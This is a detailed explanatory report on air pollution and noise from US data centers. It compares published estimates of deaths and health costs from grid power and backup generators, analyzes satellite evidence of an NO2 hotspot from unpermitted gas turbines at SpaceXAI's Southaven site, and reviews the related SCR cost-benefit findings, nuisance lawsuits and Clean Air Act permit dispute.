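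People usually quote the figures from the high-growth case, which are about 1,300 deaths, 600,000 cases of asthma symptoms and a cost of more than $20 billion a year. The range is wide, from 947 to 1,576 deaths and from $16 billion to $26 billion. Early coverage gave the year as 2030 because the first version of the paper did.

Growth may fall between the two cases. If electricity use rises at a steady rate from Smith and colleagues' estimate for 2024 to their central forecast for 2030, it will reach about 430 terawatt-hours in 2028. At the same cost per megawatt-hour, the health cost would be about $15.5 billion, and there would be around 940 deaths.

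The study's asthma figure is a count of episodes of symptoms, such as wheezing or using an inhaler, and one child can have many in a year. News From The States reported it as "roughly 600,000 asthma cases," but COBRA counts new cases of asthma separately and values each at about $80,000. At that price, 600,000 new cases would cost $48 billion, more than twice the study's total for all health effects.

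Han and colleagues call the national burden small compared with the harm from all fuel burning. They are more concerned about how quickly it is growing and how unevenly it falls. In the worst-affected county, the cost per household in 2023 was roughly $330, about seven times the national average and about 200 times the cost in the least-affected county. The second comparison is less useful because the cost there was under $2.

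Several counties in West Virginia are among the worst affected, partly because their coal plants supply data centers in Virginia. Chen and colleagues also find a mismatch between the places that host data centers and the places where people die from the pollution. Even if a county refuses every data center, its residents can still breathe pollution from power plants that supply data centers elsewhere.

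### Virginia's diesel generators

Backup generators account for a small part of the national estimate, but Virginia has many of them. As of December 2024, its data center permits allowed them to emit about 13,000 tons of NOx and 600 tons of PM2.5 a year, mostly in the suburbs of Washington, D.C. Assuming actual emissions are 10% of those limits, Han and colleagues estimate 13 to 19 deaths and a health cost of $220 million to $300 million a year.

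The generators would cause this much harm while producing very little electricity. If they emit 15 kilograms of NOx per megawatt-hour, the rate for diesel without exhaust controls, they would produce only about 79,000 megawatt-hours. *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy* (Muller, 2026) reports that Virginia's data centers used 46.4 million megawatt-hours in 2025, so the generators would supply less than 0.2% of their electricity.

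Montgomery County, Maryland, has the highest total cost, at $19.9 million. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the largest concentration of data centers, has a cost of $5.4 million. The pollution drifts across the state line into places where more people live, so Virginia officials' decisions to approve generators also affect people in Maryland.

If the generators emitted everything their permits allow, the cost would rise tenfold, to between $2.2 billion and $3.0 billion a year. Han and colleagues treat this as a hypothetical upper limit that would require a long regional power cut. The 10% figure is also an assumption, and the estimated cost is proportional to it. Metered fuel use at each site would give a much better estimate.

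Data centers might run their backup generators more in the future if grid operators ask them to do so when power is short. Han and colleagues cite a US Department of Energy report suggesting this could happen about 15 days a year. Many generators in one area would then run at once, causing a brief peak in pollution that could be especially harmful but wouldn't show up in an annual average.

### Muller's $25 billion

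Nicholas Muller, an economist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimates the damage from data center electricity at about $25 billion in 2025. About four-fifths of that is climate damage, so the total is not comparable to estimates of the health cost alone. Air pollution accounts for $4.6 billion.

Muller starts with the power capacity and cooling overhead of about 2,800 individual data centers. Assuming average use of 55% of capacity, they consumed 251 terawatt-hours. Muller multiplies this consumption by the average emissions rate of each grid region, then estimates deaths with AP4, a model whose mortality formula has the same form as COBRA's. AP4 counts only deaths from PM2.5, valued at about $10 million each. Muller values climate damage at about $190 per ton of carbon dioxide.

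The published range of $10 billion to $33 billion comes from changing these assumptions one at a time:

| | Climate damage | Air pollution damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | $20.0 billion | $4.6 billion | $24.6 billion |
| Data centers use 75% of capacity | $27.3 billion | $6.3 billion | $33.6 billion |
| Climate damage of about $50 per ton | $5.3 billion | $4.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
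| Deaths rise more steeply with PM2.5 | $20.0 billion | $10.7 billion | $30.7 billion |

The air pollution damage in Muller's study is greatest in large cities, including Houston, Dallas and Chicago, because so many people there breathe the extra PM2.5. Some of those people live near data centers, but the pollution comes from power plants that may be far away. The climate damage falls on the whole world, mostly in future years. Fortune (2026) nevertheless presented the findings as a story about the health of Americans living near data centers.

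About a fifth of the damage comes from 121 cryptocurrency mining sites. Muller attributes 15% of the total, or $3.7 billion, to AI, based on an IEA estimate of AI's share of data center electricity in 2024. More recent estimates of that share are higher.

Muller argues that the damage from AI is probably small compared with its benefits. If AI raised US economic output by 0.5%, the damage would equal 2.4% of the gain. This comparison helps in judging whether the country is better off overall, but not in deciding who should pay. California produces 37% of the data processing industry's national output, while data centers in the state cause 2% of the damage. In North Dakota, the damage is more than five times the industry's local output. If the gains are as large as Muller suggests, the companies could afford to prevent much of the harm.

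Muller's air pollution estimate is $18 per megawatt-hour of electricity, compared with $35 for grid power in Han and colleagues' 2023 estimate. Han and colleagues place a higher value on each death, which explains about half of the gap. They also include ozone and nonfatal illness, which Muller leaves out. With the steeper link between PM2.5 and deaths, though, Muller's figure would be $43. A government could use these estimates to support a pollution charge anywhere from $18 to $43 per megawatt-hour.

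### Average and marginal pollution

Both studies use a region's average emissions, not the marginal emissions of the plants that respond to a new data center.

Suppose a region gets 40% of its electricity from nuclear and renewable plants, 40% from gas and 20% from coal. If gas does $10 of harm to health per megawatt-hour, coal does $100 and the other plants do none, the average is $24. But a new data center adds $10 of harm per megawatt-hour if a gas plant supplies it, and $100 if a coal plant does. The average can therefore be a far too high or far too low estimate of the added harm.

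*Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) recommends marginal methods for deciding where to put a new data center. Averages are more defensible for assigning shares of existing harm, because under marginal methods every electricity user could claim that it was there first and that other users caused the coal plant's pollution.

Two studies that estimate how power plants respond to data center demand reach opposing results. Chen and colleagues model which plants run to meet the demand, then track the pollution with a full atmospheric chemistry model. They estimate 650 deaths for 2023, 513 from PM2.5 and 137 from ozone, which is about 60% more than the 401 deaths that Han and colleagues attribute to grid power. Chen and colleagues find the largest effects in the Midwest, where coal plants respond to the demand and ammonia in the air helps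 PM2.5 form.

*The Environmental Costs and Geography of U.S. Data Center Expansion* (Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber, 2026) uses marginal damages of $3.76 to $17.06 per megawatt-hour, depending on the region. Even if every data center had been in the most harmful region, the total for 2023 would have been about $3 billion, half of Han and colleagues' $6.2 billion for grid power. The studies also use different pollution models and price harm differently, so the gap doesn't show that averages overstate the damage. Chen and colleagues probably have the better estimate of deaths in 2023, since they model power plants' response to demand and atmospheric chemistry in more detail.

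### Old data and clean-power contracts

COBRA's baseline emissions for 2023 and 2028 are projections from 2016 data and account only for regulations in place by May 2018. Han and colleagues acknowledge that later changes may affect their results. Coal plants that have closed since then would make the estimates too high, while plants that utilities have kept open to serve data centers would make them too low. Muller uses 2025 records for sulfur dioxide and NOx but had to use 2021 figures for the PM2.5 that plants emit directly.

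Companies could also object that neither study credits them for the clean power they buy. A new wind farm lowers the estimates only by lowering its region's average emissions, which spreads the reduction across every electricity user there. So a company that has paid for a lot of new clean power probably does less net harm than these methods suggest.

The national estimates, which cover grid power and, in Han and colleagues' case, backup generators, also leave out a growing source of pollution, the gas turbines that some data centers use as their main power supply. The satellite study *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (2026) found that such turbines had created a pollution hotspot across state lines.

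### Moving computing to reduce the harm

Some computing can run in one place as easily as another, and some can wait a few hours. Large operators already move work between data centers to save money or cut carbon emissions. Han and colleagues propose that they also take account of health. For each site and time, the operator would calculate

cost per megawatt-hour = electricity price + health cost + (carbon price × tons of carbon dioxide)

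and send work to the sites with the lowest totals, as far as capacity allows. Suppose electricity costs $60 at one site and $70 at another, but the health cost is $80 at the first and only $20 at the second. The first site emits 0.4 tons of carbon dioxide and the second 0.5. With a carbon price of $50 a ton, the totals are $160 and $115, so the work would go to the second site even though its electricity is more expensive and emits more carbon.

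Han and colleagues tested the idea on Meta's published electricity use at 13 US sites in 2023, using estimates of marginal emissions and deaths updated every five minutes. When they moved work to minimize carbon alone, emissions fell 7% but the health cost rose 3%.

Adding the health cost to the calculation gave much better results. These are the changes with a carbon price of $50 a ton:

| Most electricity a site could use, compared with normal | Health cost | Electricity cost | Carbon dioxide |
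|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | −11% | −2% | −1% |
| 1.5 times | −25% | −3% | −2% |
| 2 times | −42% | −4% | −3% |

In the middle case, the health cost fell from $393 million to $294 million a year. Han and colleagues call the results illustrative, and real savings would probably be smaller. The test assumes that all work can move to any site with room for it, but sending a Virginia chatbot user's request to Oregon may delay the answer more than the user would like. The test also leaves out the cost of spare servers, though some may already exist, since Muller assumes that data centers use only 55% of their capacity. If an operator moved hundreds of megawatts at once, different power plants might respond, and the estimates used to plan the move could be wrong.

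Training is easier to move to another location than chatbot requests because nobody is waiting for an immediate answer. Han and colleagues estimate that training a model the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 would use about 30 million kilowatt-hours. The health cost would be $0.23 million in Prineville, Oregon, and $2.5 million in Altoona, Iowa. The electricity would cost just over $2 million in either place, so a developer that compared only electricity bills would see almost no difference.

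Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues conclude that policies to influence where data centers are located would do little to limit pollution. They estimate that about 97% of the growth in data centers' air pollution damage between 2024 and 2030 will come from the amount of electricity they use, and only about 3% from changes in where they are.

That conclusion goes further than their evidence. The 3% figure shows that companies' current plans don't shift data centers toward much dirtier grids, but it doesn't show how much harm better locations could prevent. In their data, a megawatt-hour does more than four times as much damage in the worst region as in the best. They are right, though, that a good location can't make up for unlimited growth. If electricity use tripled, total harm would more than double even with a 25% cut in harm per megawatt-hour.

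Moving work between data centers also changes who breathes the pollution. A schedule that minimizes the national health cost could send more work to sites supplied by power plants in thinly populated areas. Fewer people would be harmed, but each of them might breathe more pollution. Han and colleagues say their method could limit the health cost in each region, but they haven't tested how much of the national saving would remain.

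## What do on-site turbines and noise do to people living nearby?

The best-studied on-site power source at a data center is the group of gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, that supplies SpaceXAI's Colossus 2. The first turbines arrived in August 2025. By July 2026 the site had 68, totaling about 1.8 gigawatts, and only 14 had selective catalytic reduction (SCR) to remove NOx. Mississippi let the turbines run without air permits because it classified them as mobile equipment.

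### The NO2 hotspot

SpaceXAI doesn't publish hourly emissions from the turbines, but satellites can detect NO2 from the sunlight it absorbs. NASA's TEMPO instrument scans the country every daylight hour. Will Qiang, Bo Huang, Xingjian Liu and Harry Lee used its data in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, published in November 2026.

They compared the air within 5 kilometers of the turbines with the air 10 to 20 kilometers away, weighting the more distant area to match the nearer one in land use, traffic and past NO2. They then compared each early-afternoon scan in 2026 with scans from the same date and hour in 2024 and 2025. One unit of NO2 here is a million billion molecules above each square centimeter of ground. If NO2 near the turbines rose from 2.2 units to 3.5, while still weather raised the comparison area from 2.1 to 2.3, the gap between the two would grow from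 0.1 to 1.2. The method would count an increase of 1.1, which excludes the 0.2 due to weather.

From April to July 2026, the NO2 gap grew by 1.10 units (95% confidence interval 0.58 to 1.66), which equals 49% of the average NO2 near the turbines in the two previous years. In August and September it grew by 2.69 units. Weaker winds explain about a third of the difference between the two periods.

To find out how unusual this was, Qiang and colleagues used a second satellite instrument to score Southaven and 655 other urban locations:

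score = (2026 gap − average gap in 2020–2025) ÷ (usual yearly variation + uncertainty in 2026)

Southaven scored 4.63, and no other location scored above 1.82. The highest score anywhere in the previous six years was 2.68.

The evidence that the turbines caused the rise in NO2 is strong. The increase grew as SpaceXAI added turbines without SCR, stretched downwind, and fell by half within about 4 kilometers. Two nearby gas plants owned by the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) would have had to emit about 75 times as much NOx as they did to produce it. Construction doesn't explain it either, because NO2 didn't rise during the months of construction before the turbines arrived, or at a large data center campus under construction in Louisiana.

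About 116,000 people live in the hotspot, the area where NO2 rose by at least half a unit between April and September. Two-thirds of them are in Tennessee. They are poorer than residents of the two surrounding counties, and more of them are Black:

| | Hotspot | Shelby County, Tennessee | DeSoto County, Mississippi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black residents | 76% | 52% | 33% |
| Residents below the poverty line | 27% | 18% | 10% |

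On the Tennessee side of the hotspot, 93% of residents are Black. This disparity comes from the turbines' location. Among neighborhoods at a similar distance and direction from the site, those with more Black residents did not have a larger increase. In July, Reuters' *Pollution from Musk’s unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* (2026) had drawn attention to the disparity.

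The satellites measure all the NO2 in the lower atmosphere, so they can't show how much people breathe at street level. The nearest recently active regulatory NO2 monitor is 25 kilometers away, outside the hotspot, and federal data through May contain no 2026 readings from it. NO2 clearly rose over these neighborhoods, but nobody has published a reliable ground-level figure.

### From NOx to deaths

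To estimate deaths, Qiang and colleagues first calculated how much NOx the turbines emit. For each turbine, they multiplied capacity by running hours, fuel use per megawatt-hour and NOx emitted per unit of fuel. They took the hours from the operator's June records and assumed that a running turbine produces 80% of its maximum power. The total was 216 kilograms an hour, or about 1,900 metric tons a year. That is about five times the annual limit for the permanent power plant SpaceXAI is building at the same site.

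A model called InMAP then estimated where the NOx travels and how much of it turns into PM2.5. The last step calculates deaths in nearly the same way as COBRA, but for people aged 30 and over and with a link between PM2.5 and deaths slightly weaker than the lower of COBRA's two values. The result is about 4.4 deaths a year nationwide, or $49 million in damage at $11.3 million per death.

The estimate for this unusual hotspot is only four deaths because NOx takes hours to form particles, and by then the wind has carried it far away and diluted it. Only half of the estimated deaths occur within about 150 kilometers of the site. Mississippi, which allowed the turbines, has 18% of the deaths, Tennessee has 35%, and other states have the remaining 47%.

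The estimate leaves out the particles the turbines emit directly, the ozone that NOx helps form, and the direct effects of breathing NO2, such as childhood asthma. NO2 exposure is highest close to the turbines, and about 30,000 children live in the hotspot. The estimate therefore probably understates the total harm, and understates the neighbors' share of it even more. Ozone was already a problem in the area. According to Scientific American, the American Lung Association gave both Shelby and DeSoto counties an F for high-ozone days. Shelby's grade used data from 2022 to 2024, before the Southaven turbines arrived.

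### A second estimate, four times as high

In *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026) used the plume itself, instead of operating records, to estimate emissions. They also used TEMPO and also found that NO2 near the turbines had risen by about half, but they put average NOx emissions after February 2026 at 870 ± 165 kilograms an hour.

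They rotated each scan so that the wind always blew in the same direction, then averaged two weeks of scans to make the plume stand out. They subtracted the NO2 normally over the city before the turbines arrived, then estimated the turbines' emissions from the wind speed and the NO2 in each slice of the plume. When they tested the method on seven power plants with continuous monitors in their stacks, its results were too low by a factor of 1.78, so they multiplied their first estimate for Southaven, 489 kilograms an hour, by that factor.

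The result is 19 times the hourly limit in the permit for the permanent plant. This comparison shows how much cleaner the site could be, but it doesn't prove a violation, because the limit doesn't apply to the temporary turbines.

If emissions stayed at 870 kilograms an hour all year, the same health model would give about 18 deaths and $200 million in damage. This matters more than most of the other assumptions:

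| Assumption | Deaths a year |
|---|---|
| Main estimate by Qiang and colleagues | 4.4 |
| Running turbines produce 60% or 100% of maximum power | 3.3 or 5.4 |
| EASIUR, a different pollution model | 1.5 |
| AP4, another model, with exhaust released at ground level | 6.0 |
| Steeper link between PM2.5 and deaths, from a newer study | 8.5 |
| Emissions estimated by Gauld and colleagues | About 18 |

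The lower emissions estimate has good support. Qiang and colleagues checked it against scheduled gas deliveries to the site, which imply 181 to 309 kilograms an hour from mid-July to September. They also found that stack tests of two similar turbines in California measured 0.36 and 0.38 kilograms of NOx per megawatt-hour, close to their own figure for those models. To emit 870 kilograms an hour while producing the electricity in the study's inventory, the Southaven turbines without SCR would have to release about 1.9 kilograms per megawatt-hour, roughly five times the tested rates.

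However, Gauld and colleagues observed the actual plume, whereas the stack tests were done on other machines. The water injection that limits NOx in most of the Southaven turbines may not work as well as it did in California. Or the satellite method may overestimate emissions in a city, since the seven plants used to correct it had no large urban sources nearby. Even the uncorrected estimate of 489 kilograms is more than twice the lower estimate, so the correction alone doesn't explain the gap.

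Testing the exhaust of the Southaven turbines would resolve most of this. Mississippi requires performance tests of the 14 turbines with SCR, but those turbines account for only about 2% of the NOx in the inventory.

### Is SCR worth the cost?

Adding selective catalytic reduction (SCR) to every turbine that lacks it would prevent about 88% of the estimated deaths. Even without new equipment, SpaceXAI could prevent 20 to 34% by running its cleanest turbines first.

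Qiang and colleagues compared the costs and benefits of SCR for 29 of the turbines without it. If the turbines had come with SCR, the equipment would have cost $96.7 million to install and $5.28 million a year to run. It would prevent $23.8 million in health damage a year. Over several years, the ratio of benefits to costs is

(yearly benefit × delay factor × annuity factor) ÷ (installation + yearly running cost × annuity factor)

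The delay factor, 0.816, allows for the fact that cleaner air prevents some deaths only years later. The annuity factor converts a series of yearly amounts into today's money, counting later years for less. At a discount rate of 7% it is 12.41 for 30 years, so the ratio is

(23.8 × 0.816 × 12.41) ÷ (96.7 + 5.28 × 12.41) = 1.49

Leaving out taxes and insurance, which are partly transfers of money and not real costs to society, raises the ratio to 1.62. The result changes completely if the calculation covers a shorter period or a single state:

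| | Benefits | Costs | Benefits ÷ costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| New turbines, 30 years, all states | $241 million | $162 million | 1.49 |
| New turbines, 30 years, Mississippi only | $44 million | $162 million | 0.27 |
| New turbines, 2 years, all states | $35 million | $106 million | 0.33 |
| Retrofit, remaining time at Southaven | About $9 million | About $123 million | Under 0.08 |

Most of the turbines without SCR have to leave Southaven by July 2027. The health benefits of retrofitting them now would be worth less than 8% of the cost by then, so a regulator who considered only this site would reject the retrofit. But the turbines can keep running elsewhere for decades. Solaris Energy Infrastructure, which leases them to SpaceXAI, depreciates its turbines over 25 years. South Australia bought nine similar turbines in 2017 for an emergency power plant, and by the end of 2022 all nine were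 running at other power stations under 25-year leases. If each site's regulator considers only the next year or two, a turbine may never get SCR.

Selective catalytic reduction (SCR) works on mobile turbines. Two mobile turbines in Roseville, California, of a model also used in Southaven, have SCR and emitted about 2 parts per million of NOx in tests. The federal limit for new temporary turbines is 25 parts per million.

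The 30-year benefit-cost ratio for SCR depends on where the turbine operates. At Southaven's benefit per ton of NOx, SCR is clearly worth the cost. At a data center in Abilene, Texas, where the same pollution would cause fewer deaths, the ratio is about 1, and at a site in the Texas Panhandle it is below 0.9. Small amounts of ammonia escape from SCR and form PM2.5, which lowers the Southaven ratio to between 1.20 and 1.47 at the ammonia levels allowed for the permanent plant. Including ozone but not ammonia would raise the Southaven ratio to between 1.81 and 1.98.

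If the turbines emit four times as much NOx as the inventory lists and SCR still removes 90% of it, the health benefits of a retrofit would cover its cost in under two years, instead of 12 to 14. But they would cover only about 30% of the cost before the turbines leave Southaven, so the best time to install SCR is before a turbine first goes into service.

The decision will affect many other sites. Qiang and colleagues estimate that each gigawatt of turbines without SCR causes about 3.4 deaths a year when the turbines run as much as Southaven's and have as many people downwind. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site power by 2030. If all of it ran under those conditions without SCR, it would cause roughly 50 to 90 deaths a year, in addition to the several hundred that researchers attribute to grid power.

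### Are the turbines worse than the grid?

The best evidence in SpaceXAI's favor comes from the same study. If the company bought its electricity from the grid instead, power plants elsewhere in the region would have to run more, and some of them burn coal.

NOx from the turbines does about $10 of health damage per megawatt-hour, compared with $2.75 for NOx from the grid. But coal plants also emit sulfur dioxide and particles. When Qiang and colleagues added those pollutants for both sources, the damage came to about $16 per megawatt-hour for each. Coal supplies 28% of the grid electricity in this comparison but causes 99% of the sulfur dioxide damage. In the other health models, the turbines do between 0.6 and 1.4 times as much damage as the grid.

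This comparison is good evidence against the claim that on-site gas power is always dirtier than the grid, but it is a weaker defense of these particular turbines. With SCR, they would do only 30 to 75% as much damage as the grid, so SpaceXAI had a clearly better option. The comparison also leaves out ozone and the direct effects of NO2. A family in Southaven can learn little from it about their own exposure, because the turbines move pollution from distant power plants to their neighborhood. If emissions are actually 870 kilograms an hour for the same amount of electricity, the turbines do nearly three times as much damage as the grid.

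### What air monitors have found

SpaceXAI says on its *Greater Memphis Area Site Updates* page that monitoring shows local air quality "continues to meet or exceed EPA standards." The statement doesn't include the readings, the pollutants measured, or the monitors' locations.

The claim could still be true, because NO2 can rise by half and remain below the federal limit. But meeting the standard doesn't show that the turbines are harmless, since pollution below the legal limit can still harm people.

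Residents have tried to measure the pollution themselves. Taylor Logsdon, who lives near the plant with her husband and children, set up three outdoor monitors. Scientific American reports that a preliminary analysis of four months of readings found PM2.5 above the EPA's daily standard about a third of the time. If the readings are accurate, the pollution is a serious problem whether or not the plant is causing it.

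The monitors can't show how much of the PM2.5 came from the turbines. PM2.5 also comes from traffic, wildfire smoke and other industry, and most of the turbines' NOx turns into particles only after it has left the neighborhood. It is also hard to know whether the air got worse without readings from before August 2025. An NO2 monitor would be more useful, especially if wind direction were recorded too, because NO2 from the turbines should rise when the wind blows from the site. Comparing several monitors on different sides of the site would also help.

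The evidence from other data centers is thinner. *We Are the Last of the Forgotten* (Chow, 2025), a TIME investigation, linked Colossus 1 to surges in pollution in a historically Black part of Memphis. Qiang and colleagues found a small rise in NO2 there in late 2024, about 0.25 units, but they couldn't separate the data center's emissions from those of a TVA gas plant less than 2 kilometers away. They found no significant change at Abilene, where a 2025 permit application lists ten turbines, all with SCR. This is consistent with SCR working, but the method would probably have missed an increase there of less than 0.4 units.

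The Southaven turbines will provide another test as they leave. If the ones without SCR cause the hotspot, NO2 should fall sharply in 2027.

### How loud is it?

The Southaven turbines also make a constant noise, which Scientific American compares to a plane taking off and never leaving. Sound levels use a logarithmic scale:

decibels = 10 × log₁₀(sound intensity ÷ faintest intensity people can hear)

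A 10-decibel increase means ten times the sound intensity, but people hear it as about twice as loud. Two identical turbines together are 3 decibels louder than one.

In March 2026 the acoustics firm Roland, Woolworth & Associates reported that low-frequency noise from the plant could be 4 to 16 times as loud as the usual background noise in a quiet suburb, depending on distance. By the rule of thumb above, that is a difference of 20 to 40 decibels. The site had less than 0.7 gigawatts of turbines then and has had about 1.8 since July. If the newer turbines are as loud as the older ones and run as much, they have added about 4 decibels.

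Most noise rules use A-weighted decibels (dBA), which give less weight to low-pitched sounds because human ears are less sensitive to them. For example, a low hum of 60 decibels at 100 hertz counts as about 41 dBA.

This is reasonable for a person standing outdoors, but it can understate the problem for someone trying to sleep indoors, because walls block low-pitched sound less well. Suppose a hiss and a hum both measure 45 dBA outside a house. If the walls take 25 decibels off the hiss but only 10 off the hum, the hiss reaches the bedroom at 20 dBA and the hum at 35 dBA. *FDTD Model of Noise Pollution from an AI Data Center* (Buxton, 2026) says that about 2.5% of people may be unusually sensitive to low frequencies, which could help explain why low-frequency noise accounts for a large share of complaints.

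The World Health Organization recommends keeping nighttime noise below 40 dBA outdoors, averaged over a year, and below 30 dBA indoors. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid collected neighborhood measurements near data centers that range from 40 to 59 decibels, so most of these neighborhoods may exceed the outdoor guideline. But a short measurement isn't a yearly average, and the comparison also depends on whether the levels are A-weighted, as the guideline is. Buxton cites reports of about 60 decibels near data centers, which is 20 decibels above the outdoor guideline if the figure is A-weighted, but only about 1 decibel above if it is the unweighted level of a 100-hertz hum. A useful noise study would publish weighted and unweighted levels, day and night, from before and after the data center opened.

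### Hills, walls and trees

Noise can also differ a lot between two houses at the same distance from a data center. Buxton simulated how a 100-hertz hum would spread up to 2.5 kilometers in every direction from an AI data center under construction in Beaver County, Pennsylvania. The model uses vertical slices of the landscape, each with a grid of points 17 centimeters apart, and recalculates the pressure and movement of the air at each point 10,000 times per simulated second.

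In open, flat country, sound falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. The simulation assumes 100 decibels at 10 meters from the source, which by that rule would fall to 60 decibels at 1 kilometer and 52 at 2.5 kilometers. The site lies beside the Ohio River, with steep ground on both sides. Slopes facing the data center got more noise than the flat-ground rule predicts, while places behind the hills got much less. Warm air above cooler ground, which is common at night, bent some of the sound back down and added 2 to 3 decibels in places.

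Buxton expects trees to do little to reduce the noise. A 100-hertz sound wave is 3.4 meters long, much larger than leaves and twigs, so it passes through them easily. Long waves also bend over walls more readily than short ones, which may be partly why a $7 million sound wall in Southaven does little to quiet the plant for its neighbors.

The simulation is useful for deciding where to put microphones and barriers. Residents can't use it to predict how loud the data center will be, because it assumes 100 decibels at the source and real equipment produces many frequencies at once.

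### Noise and health

Noise can wake people or keep them from falling asleep, and it can raise heart rate and blood pressure. Researchers have linked long exposure to high blood pressure and heart disease. Nearly all of this evidence comes from traffic and aircraft, though, and data centers make a different kind of noise:

| Effect | Evidence from other noise | Evidence from data centers and their turbines |
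|---|---|---|
| Annoyance | Consistent, including for low-frequency noise | Many complaints |
| Poor sleep | Links with intermittent and sudden noise | Residents' accounts |
| High blood pressure and heart disease | Links with intermittent and sudden noise | No measured rates of illness |
| Anxiety and depression | Links with traffic and aircraft noise | No measured rates of illness |
| Weaker reading or reasoning | Links with aircraft noise, and recently with low-frequency noise | No test results |

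The middle column comes from research that Buxton summarizes. Buxton also says that noise above 60 decibels from older data centers has harmed neighbors' health, but gives no rates of illness.

A steady hum may be better or worse for residents than traffic noise at the same level. Sudden noises are more likely to wake people, so a hum may disturb sleep less. But traffic usually gets quieter at night, while data centers and their turbines keep running. Some residents may get used to a steady sound, while others may find it harder to bear because it never stops.

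There is good evidence that the noise annoys people living nearby, and it probably disrupts sleep where it is plainly audible in bedrooms. It could plausibly raise the risk of heart disease in people whose sleep suffers for years, but the traffic studies are not a sound basis for estimating by how much. Researchers could learn more by recording sleep and blood pressure in homes at different distances from a data center, ideally starting before it opens. Southaven would be an imperfect place to start, because dozens of gas turbines are probably much louder than the fans and chillers of a data center that takes its power from the grid.

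### The noise lawsuits

On June 8, 2026, Logsdon and two other Southaven residents, Jason Haley and Preston Herrington, sued xAI, SpaceX and MZX Tech, the SpaceX subsidiary that owns the power plant site. They filed in federal court in Oxford, Mississippi, according to Reuters' *Musk’s xAI, SpaceX hit with class action over data center ‘nuisance’* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Musk's xAI and SpaceX sued over disruptions from data center plant* (2026) reports that they want to represent a class of more than 10,000 people and accuse the companies of negligence, public nuisance and private nuisance.

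The complaint describes squealing, roaring, rumbling and humming that travel into people's homes. According to the complaint, the noise began in August 2025 and xAI added more turbines that December, after one plaintiff had complained to local law enforcement and e-mailed the mayor, SuperTalk's *Mississippi residents sue xAI, SpaceX over noise complaints* reports. The residents allege that the noise and vibration disrupt their sleep, keep them from enjoying their homes and yards, and lower their property values, the Mississippi Free Press' *Southaven residents sue xAI alleging near constant noise from gas turbines* reports.

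These are allegations, and the companies have asked the court to dismiss several of the claims. They argue that those claims rest on "flawed legal theories" and don't justify making the companies hand over evidence, according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'*. The residents have since agreed to drop SpaceX from the case, Law360's *Residents Ask To Drop SpaceX From Data Center Noise Suit* reports, which would leave xAI and MZX Tech as defendants.

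The gaps in the medical evidence may matter less in this case than they do in public health. A private nuisance claim is about unreasonable interference with the use of someone's property, so residents may win by showing that they can't sleep or sit outside, without proving that the noise made them ill. If the case goes ahead, it could also produce the continuous sound measurements that are still missing.

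A second class action, filed in Tennessee on September 23, 2026, makes similar claims for residents of southern Memphis. It also alleges that the data centers and turbines have deposited dust and ash on residents' property, according to *Memphis Area Data Center Nuisance, Environmental Harm and Injuries Litigation*, a page by Lieff Cabraser, one of the law firms that brought the case. Gas turbines normally produce very little ash, so the residents will probably need laboratory analysis to show where the ash came from.

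## How did SpaceXAI run dozens of turbines without air permits, and what have the courts said?

The NAACP, a civil rights organization, filed the main pollution case against SpaceXAI in April 2026, alleging that the company ran its power plant's temporary turbines without an air permit. That is easier to prove than the claim of the residents suing over noise, who have to show that the plant seriously disturbs them. Mississippi's environmental regulator had told SpaceXAI it didn't need a permit because the turbines sat on trailers. A federal judge rejected that argument in October, but she has not yet decided whether the company broke the law or what it should have to do about it.

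### The permit rule

Under the Clean Air Act, each state writes a plan for keeping its air within federal limits. Once the EPA approves the plan, federal courts can enforce it. The NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) explains that Mississippi's plan requires a construction permit for any new stationary source of air pollution, unless a specific exemption applies. The plan also requires a "major" source to have a permit under the federal New Source Review program.

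In an area that meets federal air standards, as DeSoto County officially does, a plant like this counts as major if it has the potential to emit 250 tons a year of a regulated pollutant. Its owner must show through air modeling that the plant won't cause a violation of those standards, and the public gets a chance to comment. The permit must also set emission limits based on the best available control technology. Regulators determine those limits case by case, looking for the largest reduction the plant can achieve after they weigh cost and energy use. A permit wouldn't automatically have required selective catalytic reduction (SCR) on every turbine, but the regulator would have had to consider it before any of them ran.

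"Potential to emit" means what a plant would release if it ran at full capacity all year, unless a permit limits it to less. The NAACP calculated that the 27 turbines at Southaven in December 2025 could emit 1,733 tons of NOx a year, nearly seven times the threshold. Regulators use the total because they count the equipment at a plant together. The turbines average 64 tons each, so a typical one would fall well below the threshold on its own.

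The owner needs both permits before construction starts. Under Mississippi's rules, getting a permit later doesn't release a company from liability for building without one.

### The exception for turbines on trailers

Mobile engines don't need these permits. The EPA regulates them mainly through standards that manufacturers have to meet, because it would be impractical to issue a new air permit every time a construction crew towed a generator to another site. Under federal rules, a portable engine can count as mobile, but normally not after it has stayed in one place for more than 12 months.

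SpaceXAI told the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality about its plans for Southaven on July 25, 2025. Four days later the department replied with a two-paragraph letter exempting the turbines. It called them "mobile" because each would stay on a flatbed trailer, and "temporary" because each would leave within 12 months.

Each trailer-mounted turbine weighs more than 200,000 pounds and is about 100 feet long, according to the plaintiffs' description in the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*. The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) offers a stronger argument against the exemption than size, pointing out that federal law treats any source covered by the EPA's emission standards for new stationary equipment as stationary. Those standards have long covered large gas turbines, including those "mounted on a vehicle for portability." On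 this reading, the test is whether a turbine moves while it is working, and these don't, so neither the trailer nor the departure date makes any difference.

If the 12-month condition applies to each turbine separately, a company could replace every turbine after 11 months and run a power plant for years without a permit.

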